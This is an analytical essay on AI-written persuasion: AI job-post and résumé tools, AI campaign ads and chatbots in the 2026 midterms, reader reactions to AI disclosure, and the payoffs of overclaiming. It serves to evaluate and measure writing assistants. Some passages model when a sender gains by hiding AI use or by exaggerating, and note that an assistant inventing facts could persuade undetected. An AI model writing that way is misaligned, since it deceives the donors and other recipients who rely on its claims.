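This question is about expertise in the job, not skill at writing. The résumé aid helped the worst writers most, but a poor writer may be an excellent graphic designer whose mistakes were hiding a good record. The AI Bid Writer also helped most where earlier letters had been generic, but a generic letter may have meant that the worker didn't much want the job or wasn't suited to it. If so, tailoring that letter hides useful information from employers, whereas correcting the designer's grammar helps them see a good record. The studies'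 different dates may also matter, since in 2021 employers had little reason to suspect that software had improved an applicant's writing.

### Easier job posts and no more hires

Making writing easier can cause the same trouble on the employer's side. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) describes an experiment in which an online labor market offered a random group of new employers a first draft of their job post, written by AI from a sentence or two of instructions. The experiment ran in June and July 2023 and included 181,962 employers. Among employers who received the offer, 75 percent of posts began with an AI draft, and few employers used the buttons for revising it. According to updated results in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), employers who received the offer were 19 percent more likely to post a job and spent 44 percent less time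 writing, but they did not make more hires.

A developer who judged this tool by its usage or the time it saved would have called it a success. Neither measure is a persuasiveness rating, and employers chose the AI before seeing its draft. But users notice saved time immediately, whereas a failure to find the right worker comes later and has many possible causes.

The failure to hire could have come from the extra posts or from all of them. In the 2024 draft, employers with the offer posted 20 percent more jobs, and their posts were 18 percent less likely to lead to a hire. If none of the extra posts had led to a hire and nothing else had changed, the hiring rate would have fallen by

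1 − 1/1.20 ≈ 17 percent.

The lower hiring rate could come almost entirely from employers who were never serious about hiring. Wiles and Horton believe that the AI also weakened posts that employers would have written anyway, because it spared them the effort of spelling out what the job required. Posts in the AI group were more alike, which supports this to some extent, but the number of hires alone doesn't show it.

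Most of the loss fell on jobseekers, who sent the AI group 106,565 more applications without getting any more jobs. In the 2025 summary, Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers' loss per post was six times the value of the time employers saved. Writing a post used to show that an employer was willing to spend some time on hiring. In an MIT Sloan article, Wiles suggests that charging ten cents or a dollar to use the AI could again deter some employers who are less serious about hiring.

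### The case from the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns have to reach people who did not ask to hear from them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not appeared in campaigns. Much of the evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of this and did badly. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, which Tadepalli cites. OpenAI's first report on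 foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

Tadepalli concludes that the experiments tested "easy-mode persuasion," in which participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Linch had reached a similar view in October. Simon (2026) argues more specifically, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

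The election results are weak evidence about persuasion. An AI-generated advertisement is a one-way message that is cheaper to make, while AI did best in experiments when it could hold a conversation. Simon notes that in the largest of those experiments, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more effective than static messages. Parties' spending also depends partly on how well they expect to do, and we don't know how Republicans would have done with the same number of advertisements made by people.

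Another problem with the argument from the polls is that polls include voters whom advertisements have already persuaded, so only very late changes of mind would produce a gap between the polls and the result. Polls can also miss by four points because they reach the wrong people or misjudge who will vote, so a half-point effect in the Republicans' favor could easily have gone unnoticed in those races.

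Few campaigns put a chatbot in front of voters. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that Convos, which sells such chatbots, helped ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped to help more than 100 in 2026, but had reached only about half that target when NPR spoke to the company. Some of the campaigns that tried a chatbot were unlikely to win anyway. CBS News describes a Democrat who used chatbots while running in heavily Republican West Virginia, where a loss would be very weak evidence about whether the chatbots worked.

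Political consultants find AI most valuable for work other than writing campaign messages. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2026) asked its members about the most valuable ways AI had helped them. The most common answer was drafting proposals, presentations and other internal material, at 38 percent. Only 20 percent chose writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals, down from 26 percent in 2025.

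### Getting a reply and changing a mind

The 1.7 percent response rate in Tadepalli's example is better evidence, but it measures how voters react to an unexpected political text, and perhaps to the news that a machine is answering, rather than how well the AI persuades them. NPR reports that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only if the voter replies. The 98.3 percent who did not reply therefore probably never saw anything the AI had written to persuade them.

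Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of Chris Taylor, a candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, and that just over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9 percent, responded. A partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, gave NPR a higher figure of 5 to 10 percent, though the firm has an interest in reporting high response rates.

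These rates are low, but so are response rates for most unsolicited messages, including fundraising emails. The useful comparison is with the same kind of contact made by a person, for which there is a little evidence from 2024. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) describes automated phone calls for the candidate Matt Diemer, in which a voice introduced itself as "Ashley, an artificial intelligence volunteer." The company behind the calls said that fewer than 10 percent of people pick up such calls, whether the voice is human or AI. At that rate, a better argument could not have affected most of the people called. Most of those who answered Ashley hung up within seconds.

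The effect of a campaign chatbot on everyone it contacts is roughly

share who reply × effect on those who reply.

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1.7 percent reply, and the chatbot wins over one in twenty of those who do. The campaign gains 85 votes from 1,700 conversations, which is less than 0.1 percent of the voters it texted. Even if the chatbot won over everyone who replied, support among the voters texted would rise by only 1.7 percentage points. A chatbot could therefore be as persuasive as the experiments suggest and still have no noticeable effect on an election.

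Cost estimates support the same conclusion. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI conversations would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of 25 to 52 percent would matter to a campaign, but it is modest given that the AI conversation itself costs almost nothing.

Part of the disagreement is about what persuasion means. Linch's broad definition includes getting people's attention, so a chatbot that nobody answers has failed at persuasion, whereas on a narrower definition it has had no chance to persuade anyone. Tadepalli's claim that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world fits the broad definition much better. Tadepalli also limits the claim to politics and social media, and the complaints study suggests that AI writing can work outside the laboratory when someone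 has to read it.

A campaign could separate the two problems by randomly assigning each voter who replies to talk with either an AI or a human volunteer, then comparing how many in each group voted. Response rates and election results can't substitute for this comparison.

The food bank's manager needs the broad kind of success, because an unopened email raises no money. Recipients may decide whether to open an email based on its subject line and the sender's name, before they see the argument. A paid worker comparing two emails is shown both in full, so the worker's preference may not help predict which one people would open.

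## How recipients respond when they think AI wrote the message

The recipient of an email may form an opinion of its sender as well as its argument. Suppose the food bank's manager has the assistant write a thank-you letter to someone who gave $500. The donor may not think about AI at all, may suspect it from the style, may read in the letter that AI helped write it, or may learn this later from a volunteer. Apart from that disclosure, the letter is the same in all four cases, and a rater would give it a single score, but the donor could form very different opinions of the manager.

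### When nobody mentions AI

Most recipients don't seem to suspect that AI wrote a message. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. Each participant got one of four emails generated by ChatGPT: a thank-you note from a close friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter for a data analyst job or feedback on a marketing project.

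The researchers told one group nothing about how Alex had produced the email. They told the other groups that Alex had written every word, that a chatbot had written all of it, or that it could be either. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence. In the combined score below, zero is roughly the average for the whole study.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
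|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI thought as highly of Alex as people who heard that Alex had written every word. Zhu and Molnar also worked out how likely the uncertain group must have thought it was that a chatbot wrote the email. If people weigh the two definite impressions by the probability p that AI wrote the text, their own impression should be

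(1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94).

This equals 0.13 when p is about 19 percent. For the group that heard nothing, the same calculation gives a probability of about zero.

Zhu and Molnar also call the uncertain group's impressions overly positive, because 46 percent of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That figure is a poor benchmark for a single email, since participants had used AI this way on an average of 2.25 of the 14 days (16 percent), and some of that use was presumably light editing. A guess of 19 percent was therefore not obviously naive at the time of the experiment, November 2024. Better evidence of inattention is that people made no allowance for AI at all until someone mentioned it.

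Using AI doesn't seem to make people more likely to suspect it in the messages they receive. In a later version of the research, with two experiments and more than 1,300 people, heavy users of AI were no more suspicious by default than people who never used it, as Molnar describes in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*. Setionago (2026) describes another study in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*. It found that people greatly overestimate how much others rely on AI for their messages compared with themselves. So people can believe that AI writing is common and still not think of it when they read a particular email.

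People readily consider that AI may have written a message once someone raises the possibility. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed some participants an AI-written policy message without naming an author and later asked who had written it. Of these participants, 39 percent said a human, 31 percent said AI and the rest were unsure.

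### Suspecting AI from the style

People who do wonder whether AI wrote a message have usually been bad at telling. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to spot AI-written self-presentations, such as online profiles, and did little better than chance. Participants took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although these were equally common in the AI's texts. The researchers showed that a system could use such mistaken beliefs to produce text that people judged "more human than human."

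Those experiments predate ChatGPT, and some readers have since had a lot of practice reading AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge 300 nonfiction articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. They first tested four people who never used language models, or never used them for writing. These four flagged 57 percent of the AI articles as AI-written, but also 52 percent of the human ones. They could barely tell the two apart, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

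Five people who often used language models for writing did far better on the same articles, flagging 93 percent of the AI texts and only about 4 percent of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on one article out of 300, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the AI articles or told the model to make them sound human. Individuals were less reliable, and one of the five caught only 17 percent of o1-pro's articles and none of those the model had been told to make sound human.

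The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experienced readers knew which words the models overused, such as "vibrant" and "crucial," and noticed formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings, all of which could easily appear in a single fundraising email.

Five people are a small sample, though, and newer models may write differently. The judges also knew that they were looking for AI, had articles of up to 1,000 words to work with and had to explain each decision in a paragraph. A donor skimming a 150-word email isn't looking for AI, has less text to judge and doesn't have to explain a decision. Molnar's heavy users may well have been able to recognize AI writing, but nothing prompted them to try.

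Some readers do become suspicious without being prompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which readers suspect AI wrote a book that isn't labeled as AI-generated, and contrasts this setting with experiments on disclosure. Reviews can't show how common such suspicion is, because readers who suspect nothing have no reason to mention it. People who have paid for a book and spent hours reading it also have more reason to wonder whether AI wrote it than people who get a free email.

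Recipients can also become suspicious of messages that show no sign of AI use. Cao and Li tested this in two experiments published in October 2026. Lee (2026) describes them in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article on AI-written apologies. In the first experiment, 546 people played an instructor receiving an apology from a student. In the second, 561 people played a teacher receiving a letter of thanks. Each message came with a clear sign of AI involvement, an ambiguous sign or no sign.

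Participants found messages with a sign of AI less sincere, and the clearer the sign, the larger the drop. The signs accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in perceived sincerity for apologies and 9 percent for thanks. Participants who had first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of the next message they read, even when it had no sign of AI. The more they suspected AI, the less sincere they found the message. For the letters of thanks, suspicion also made people less willing to return the kindness.

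The participants were mostly Chinese students aged 18 to 24 playing a role, so the effect on a real teacher could be smaller. But the finding is similar to one from Freelancer.com, where employers came to value tailoring in cover letters less, even when the platform's AI tool had not written them. A charity manager who writes every thank-you letter without AI could therefore get less credit for it because other charities use it.

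*AI-Mediated Communication*, an earlier study, reports three experiments on Airbnb profiles. People distrusted hosts with supposedly AI-written profiles only when they thought they were seeing both AI and human profiles, which the paper calls the Replicant Effect. This may be because, if every host used AI, its use wouldn't distinguish one host from another. Most people's inboxes now contain both AI-written and human-written messages.

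### Telling the recipient, or getting caught

People usually trust a sender less when the sender admits to using AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested this in *The Transparency Dilemma* for work ranging from messages to data analysis and art, and for people in various roles, such as supervisors and professors. The 13 experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust in the person who had used AI fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It fell less, but still fell, among people with a favorable view of technology.

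Schilke and Reimann found in the last five experiments that trust fell even further when a third party revealed the use of AI. Members of r/ChangeMyView also learned from a third party, their moderators, that researchers in Zurich had been running AI accounts there.

These results give senders a reason to hide their use of AI when exposure is unlikely. Let d be the trust a sender loses by disclosing AI use, e the larger amount lost through exposure, and q the chance of exposure. A sender who stays silent loses q × e on average, which is less than d whenever q is below d/e. If exposure would reduce trust twice as much as disclosure, silence is better for the sender's reputation unless exposure is more than 50 percent likely. In a survey experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found that participants considered disclosure important, yet gave lower ratings to messages that disclosed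 AI use.

For a letter to one donor, exposure may be unlikely. An email to the whole mailing list is riskier, because any reader who works it out can tell the others. If each of the 10,000 recipients has just a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63 percent.

The practiced readers in the experiment by Russell and colleagues may therefore matter out of proportion to their number. If 100 of a charity's 10,000 recipients can recognize AI writing, the charity has more reason to worry about them than about the 9,900 who can't.

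The penalty might shrink as AI writing becomes ordinary, though Schilke and Reimann, writing for the University of Arizona, say this is still unclear. Cao and Li's results give some reason to doubt that it will, since students are among the people most used to AI and still rated the messages lower.

### Labels and persuasion

People can lose trust in a sender and still be persuaded by the message. Gallegos and colleagues measured persuasion directly by asking 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy on a 100-point scale before and after reading a message in favor of it. The study covered four policies, including one to let colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, some saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

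The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label reduced this by 1.0 point compared with the human label (95 percent confidence interval −2.9 to +0.8) and made almost no difference compared with no label (+0.1 points, −1.7 to +2.0). It also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

The title's claim that labels do not reduce persuasion is therefore somewhat too strong. The data are consistent with an AI label reducing the message's effect by up to about 30 percent compared with a human label. Older participants responded 3.1 points less to the message under the AI label than under the human one. The AI label also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust. But the experiment does rule out a large general loss of persuasion for this kind of message.

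People often miss AI labels. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which an AI label barely changed the ratings of a text about nutrition. Only about 42 percent of those who read the labeled text reported that it had mentioned a source. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment also avoided this problem, since about 95 percent of people who saw the AI label believed it.

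In conversation, people can even be easier to persuade when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more.

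Tomaino and Jung think this happens because people enjoy changing someone's mind but believe an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it. Arguing would have reminded them of reasons for their own view. To test this, Tomaino and Jung told some participants that the AI could be persuaded. Those participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage also disappeared when participants read a message they could not answer, according to Tomaino. The food bank would therefore gain nothing from this effect in an email, although a campaign chatbot might benefit.

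Lu, Tormala and Duhachek similarly found that people were more receptive to a message they disagreed with when told it came from AI, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). This benefit may not carry over to a writing assistant either. The food bank is still asking for money, whoever wrote the email, so a donor has no reason to think it is less intent on persuading them.

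### Why thanks and arguments differ

One explanation for these results is that people value some messages as proof of effort or sincerity. A thank-you letter is evidence that the sender took the time to find the words, and that evidence is weaker if AI wrote it. The quality of an argument for a policy depends on its reasons, so who wrote it matters less.

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested two explanations for how AI use affects people's impressions of a sender. People might take AI use in itself as a sign that the sender is cold or calculating, or they might just treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence about the sender. Under either explanation, an AI label should make the sender of an apology seem less warm. But if the message makes a bad impression by blaming others, the label should make the sender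 look even worse under the first explanation and slightly better under the second.

In the first study, 119 people read either an apology or an accusation from a friend called John after a community event went badly. They rated how likely a warm person would be to send such a message (w) and how likely a cold person would be to do so (c). The researchers then calculated

w / (w + c),

which is 0.5 when the message says nothing about whether the sender is warm or cold. Without a label, the apology averaged 0.75 and the accusation 0.39. With the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI," both averaged 0.50. The change for the accusation was not statistically significant on its own.

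The second study asked 280 people how warm John seemed, on a seven-point scale, and added a message of thanks and a boast.

| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Accusation | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The AI label made John seem less warm when he apologized or gave thanks, but not when he boasted or accused. Without the label, participants rated him 1.75 points warmer when he apologized than when he accused. With it, the difference was 0.53 points, about 70 percent smaller. When asked why he had used AI, participants did not usually suggest bad motives. About half of their explanations were that he needed help finding the words, and only 6 percent were that he lacked regard for the other person.

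These results fit the second account better, though the improvements for boasts and accusations were small enough to be due to chance. A University of Michigan study also supports that account, since people doubted the authenticity of AI-written messages more readily when the messages were positive than when they were negative (Dunn, 2026, *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*). A complaint to a bank should therefore lose little of its effect if the staff suspect AI wrote it, because they aren't reading it for signs of warmth.

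How much of the work AI did also seems to matter. Lee describes a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher in which people found AI-written workplace apologies less authentic and were less willing to forgive. There was no clear penalty when the writer had used only one AI function, which Zhu and Molnar describe as translation or grammar correction. This fits the explanation, since the writer still had to decide what to say. A vague admission of help may not avoid the penalty, because Khadpe and colleagues' label mentioned only "parts" of the message and still had a large effect.

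### Whether the message or the measure explains the difference

The evidence has a gap that becomes clearer when the results are set out by what the researchers measured.

| Source | Message | Measure | Effect of believing AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Molnar | Thanks, applications, feedback | Ratings of the sender | Much lower |
| Lee, on Cao and Li | Apologies and thanks | Rated sincerity | Lower |
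| Khadpe and colleagues | Apologies and thanks | Rated warmth of the sender | Lower |
| Schilke and Reimann | Many kinds of work | Trust in the sender | Lower |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | Attitude change | No significant difference |
| Tomaino | Arguments in conversation | Attitude change | More persuasion |

The studies of thanks and apologies asked people to judge the sender or the message's sincerity, while the studies of arguments measured changes of opinion. AI labels may therefore seem harmless for arguments only because nobody in those experiments had to judge a sender. These results don't include counts of gifts, signatures or replies.

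Some evidence suggests that the effect of knowing a message came from AI depends on what is measured. Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even for data analysis, a task in which sincerity hardly matters to people. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people rated the source of some advice as less competent when they learned that it was AI, but were just as willing to use the advice. It also describes a study in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they carried an AI label, whereas the attitudes that Gallegos and colleagues measured hardly changed.

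The kind of message also seems to matter. Khadpe and colleagues used the same measure for every message, and the label's effect still depended on what John had written. Lee also mentions a review of AI disclosure in news. The ten studies in that review that isolated the effect of disclosure found no consistent loss of trust.

Both sets of findings make sense if an AI label often lowers people's opinion of the sender but makes the message less persuasive only when their decision depends on that opinion. A thank-you letter works almost entirely by showing that the manager is grateful. A fundraising appeal depends only partly on what donors think of the sender. Donors can judge whether feeding local families is a good cause without knowing who wrote the email, but they have to trust the charity's account of what it does with the money.

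Two further findings don't fit neatly with the idea that recipients mind the lost effort. *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* (Lim, Hong and Schneider, 2025), a study of 464 people, found that corporate apologies seemed less sincere when people attributed them to AI. Few people probably believed that a chief executive wrote a company's statement alone, so the lost effort should not have mattered much. In 16 experiments with 27,000 people, described in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, readers enjoyed identical pieces of creative writing less when they believed AI was involved. Changing the story's perspective or presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the effect.

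The effort explanation could still hold if readers value a story as the product of someone's effort or experience. But if "effort" covers stories and company statements as well as thank-you letters, few results could contradict the explanation. A better test would be to send real donors both thank-you letters and appeals, with and without an AI label, and count the gifts that follow.

### What a rater will miss

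The manager choosing among four drafts knows that AI wrote all of them. If knowing this makes the manager like every draft a little less, by the same amount, it doesn't affect the choice. The same is true of a paid worker who assumes that every draft is AI-written. Their preferences between drafts can be consistent and still not show how a recipient would react to finding out that AI wrote the message.

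Some drafts may be much easier to recognize as AI-written than others. A rater might find a draft polished if it calls the donor's support "crucial" and ends on a vague note of hope, but a donor who uses AI every day might recognize it at once. A plainer draft might get a lower rating and arouse no suspicion. Paying raters to look for AI writing would identify some of the suspicious drafts, but it would also make the raters far more suspicious than most recipients, who don't think about AI at all.

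Even a rater who spots the AI style may not mind it. In a study of workplace emails described by PsyPost, people generally thought AI-assisted messages were professional and effective, but were less likely to see the managers who sent them as sincere. A developer who asked raters only which email was more effective would have missed the doubts about sincerity. Paid raters also have no relationship with the sender. Nobody is thanking them or apologizing to them, so they lose nothing if the sender doesn't mean it.

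A manager who is grateful may think the draft expresses that gratitude well, but the donor has only the letter to judge whether the gratitude is real. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI-written text created more closeness than human-written text in emotional exchanges, but only when people believed a human had written it. A rater who judged those texts purely as writing might have preferred the AI's, but that choice would have been right only as long as the recipients didn't know AI had written them.

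Lee suggests that people will look for sincerity in details that only the sender could know, such as a shared memory. The researchers did not test this, but it seems plausible for the food bank. A line about the afternoon the donor spent sorting tins at the warehouse would show that the manager remembered it. The paid worker comparing drafts cannot know whether that afternoon happened.

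## When a message claims too much

*Overclaiming* means stating more, or with more confidence, than the writer can support. Suppose $20 buys a family three days of food, but the assistant writes that it buys a week's worth. A paid worker comparing drafts can't know this is wrong, and neither can most donors. The overclaim could therefore raise both the draft's rating and the number of gifts. Ratings would then predict gifts well without measuring honesty. They would mislead about gifts only if enough recipients noticed the overclaim and held it against the food bank.

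### Overclaims that go unnoticed

In the policy conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, participants could barely tell when their partner was making false claims. The researchers used software to pick out every checkable claim in the persuaders' messages and look it up on the web. They compared the share of inaccurate claims with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up." The correlation was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in that feeling.

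Accurate and inaccurate claims were also equally associated with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with changes in attitude. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did (R² = 0.75, compared with 0.89).

These are correlations, and mistakes by the fact-checking software would make the 0.05 closer to zero than the true correlation. The participants also had nothing to lose by believing a false statistic about policy, so they had little reason to look it up. These results don't suggest that false claims persuade better than true ones. But if false claims work about as well, an assistant that invents facts has an advantage because it can always make up more.

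A message can also claim too much through its tone. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead.

### Confidence that proves misplaced

A confident speaker can lose credibility when people learn that the speaker was wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports how people judged witnesses. In one case described by the British Psychological Society, there were two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. People at first believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

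The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it changed whom people believed about the accident. A donor who learns that $20 doesn't buy a week of food may likewise start to doubt the food bank's other figures.

In a follow-up with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that credibility depends on calibration, or how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Pozzi and Mazzarella found that strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who had turned out to be wrong, while weak evidence damaged trust even in one who had turned out to be right. A food bank is therefore safer quoting last year's audited cost per meal than guessing, even if a change in food prices later makes either figure wrong.

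Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, explain the penalty by treating confidence as a kind of promise. A confident speaker accepts responsibility if the message is wrong, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. In their experiments, people were more likely to follow a confident adviser than an unconfident one who gave the same advice. When the advice proved bad, they trusted the unconfident adviser more than the confident one. People also lost more trust in advisers whose confidence had persuaded them than in advisers whose competence had. A charity that persuades through its long record may therefore lose less trust after a mistake than one that relies on bold wording.

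The penalty also depends on whether people can tie the speaker to a specific claim. In an experiment from *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose a partner whose score on a task would affect their own chance of winning $50. Half of them read statements by two candidates, one who claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people in a practice round and one who expected to have scored below average. Before seeing any results, 68 percent chose the confident candidate. After learning that both had scored below average, 60 percent chose the cautious one.

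The other half watched videos in which the candidates conveyed confidence or caution only through posture and voice. In this group, 69 percent preferred the confident candidate at first, and 67 percent still did after seeing the poor scores. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to *plausible deniability*, since a candidate who only looks and sounds confident hasn't said how well he did. In a later experiment, confident body language also became a liability when it clearly referred to a claim that people could check.

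An email can't convey confidence through posture, and its recipient can reread it or forward it to someone who knows more about the subject. But its wording can be vague. "Your gift transforms lives" sounds confident without committing the food bank to anything, whereas someone could test the claim that "$20 feeds a family for a week." If plausible deniability works the same way for vague wording as it does for posture, an assistant could get most of the benefit of sounding confident with little of the risk.

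### What happens when checking costs something

In all these experiments, people were told that the speaker had been wrong, but real recipients usually have to find this out for themselves. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied how easily people could find it out. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an estimate from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise their guess. The confident advisers were about 95 percent sure of their estimates and the unconfident ones about 30 percent. Some advisers were always right in the first five rounds and others always wrong.

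In the first experiment, all 184 participants saw the correct weight after each of those rounds. They then rated the advisers' credibility as follows.

| | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped the accurate advisers and hurt the inaccurate ones, as the witness studies would predict. Sah and colleagues also measured influence, dividing how far a participant moved towards the adviser's estimate by the distance between that estimate and the participant's first guess. Accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54). But among advisers who were always wrong, the confident ones did not lose significantly more influence than the unconfident ones. People may resent misplaced confidence more than they act on that resentment, although an experiment of this size could have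 missed a moderate effect.

The second experiment divided 377 people into three groups. One group got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, one got no feedback, and one could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect guess earned two tickets.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
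| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Without feedback, confident advisers had much more influence than unconfident ones, whether or not they were right. The results were similar when feedback was for sale, because most people didn't buy it. When feedback was free, the difference was not significant. Confidence also discouraged checking. Only 35 percent of participants with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53 percent of those with an unconfident one.

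### Raising an objection and answering it

A writer can also gain credibility by raising an objection to the message and answering it. PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* describes O'Keefe's 1999 review, which combined 107 studies (20,111 participants) comparing one-sided messages with two-sided ones. The article's headline is true of only some two-sided messages. On subjects other than advertising, messages that raised an objection and answered it were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Those that left the objection unanswered were less persuasive than one-sided messages and no more credible.

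The food bank's manager could write, "You may wonder why we need money when supermarkets give us food," and explain that the charity has to pay for trucks and refrigerators. But a draft that admits that $20 lasts only three days, without addressing that weakness, might reduce donations. Admitting a weakness is therefore not automatically persuasive, and an assistant also has to answer the objection it raises.

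The advantage of answering an objection may not carry over to fundraising, which is partly advertising. In advertisements, answering an objection made no significant difference to credibility or persuasion, though few studies had tested it. O'Keefe and Hoeken also included the number of sides a message presents among the writing choices they reviewed, so any advantage is probably small and unreliable. Answering an objection may be useful mainly because it gives the assistant something forceful and true to write.

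### When an overclaim pays

Whether an overclaim pays depends mostly on how often recipients check. Suppose the food bank's manager writes to local businesses to ask for sponsorship, and 10 percent of honest letters succeed. An exaggerated letter succeeds 13 percent of the time if the business doesn't check it. With probability q, the business checks, discovers the exaggeration and says yes only 2 percent of the time. The letter's overall chance of success, in percent, is

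(1 − q) × 13 + q × 2 = 13 − 11q.

This equals the honest letter's 10 percent when q = 3/11, or about 27 percent. Below that, the exaggerated letter does better on average. The threshold is fairly high even though the manager loses eight points by getting caught and gains only three by getting away with it.

Future requests lower the threshold. Suppose the manager will send the same business n more letters, all honest, and a business that has caught the exaggeration says yes to each of them only 2 percent of the time. Getting caught now costs another eight points per later letter, so the break-even point is where 3 = 11q + 8nq, or

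q = 3 / (11 + 8n).

| Later requests to the same business | Break-even chance of checking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 11 | 3% |

A manager who writes monthly would thus lose by exaggerating in January if the chance of getting caught is more than 3 percent. If the manager exaggerates in all twelve letters, the threshold rises to about 5 percent per letter, because the manager collects the three-point gain more often. But at that rate, the business has a 46 percent chance of catching the manager by December.

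Checking may also help honest writers, which this calculation leaves out. In the experiment with feedback for sale, people with an accurate adviser moved 91 percent of the way to the adviser's estimate if they bought feedback and 58 percent if they didn't. People chose whether to buy, so part of this gap may reflect other differences between buyers and non-buyers. If checking an honest letter raised its chance of success from 10 to 12 percent, the break-even point for a single letter would fall from 27 to 23 percent.

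The chance that a business checks a letter also depends on how confident the letter sounds. Sah and colleagues' participants bought feedback about 13 percent of the time when the adviser was confident and 32 percent of the time when the adviser was not. If businesses checked a confident exaggeration 13 percent of the time, exaggerating would leave the manager better off if the manager planned one later request, but not if the manager planned three.

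People who expect to need someone's trust again seem to take this into account. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) studied leaders who knew more than their followers about a joint investment and often stood to gain more from it. The leaders sometimes did not recommend investments that could have been profitable, because they wanted to keep their credibility. A rater who scores one letter at a time has no reason to protect the food bank's credibility in the same way.

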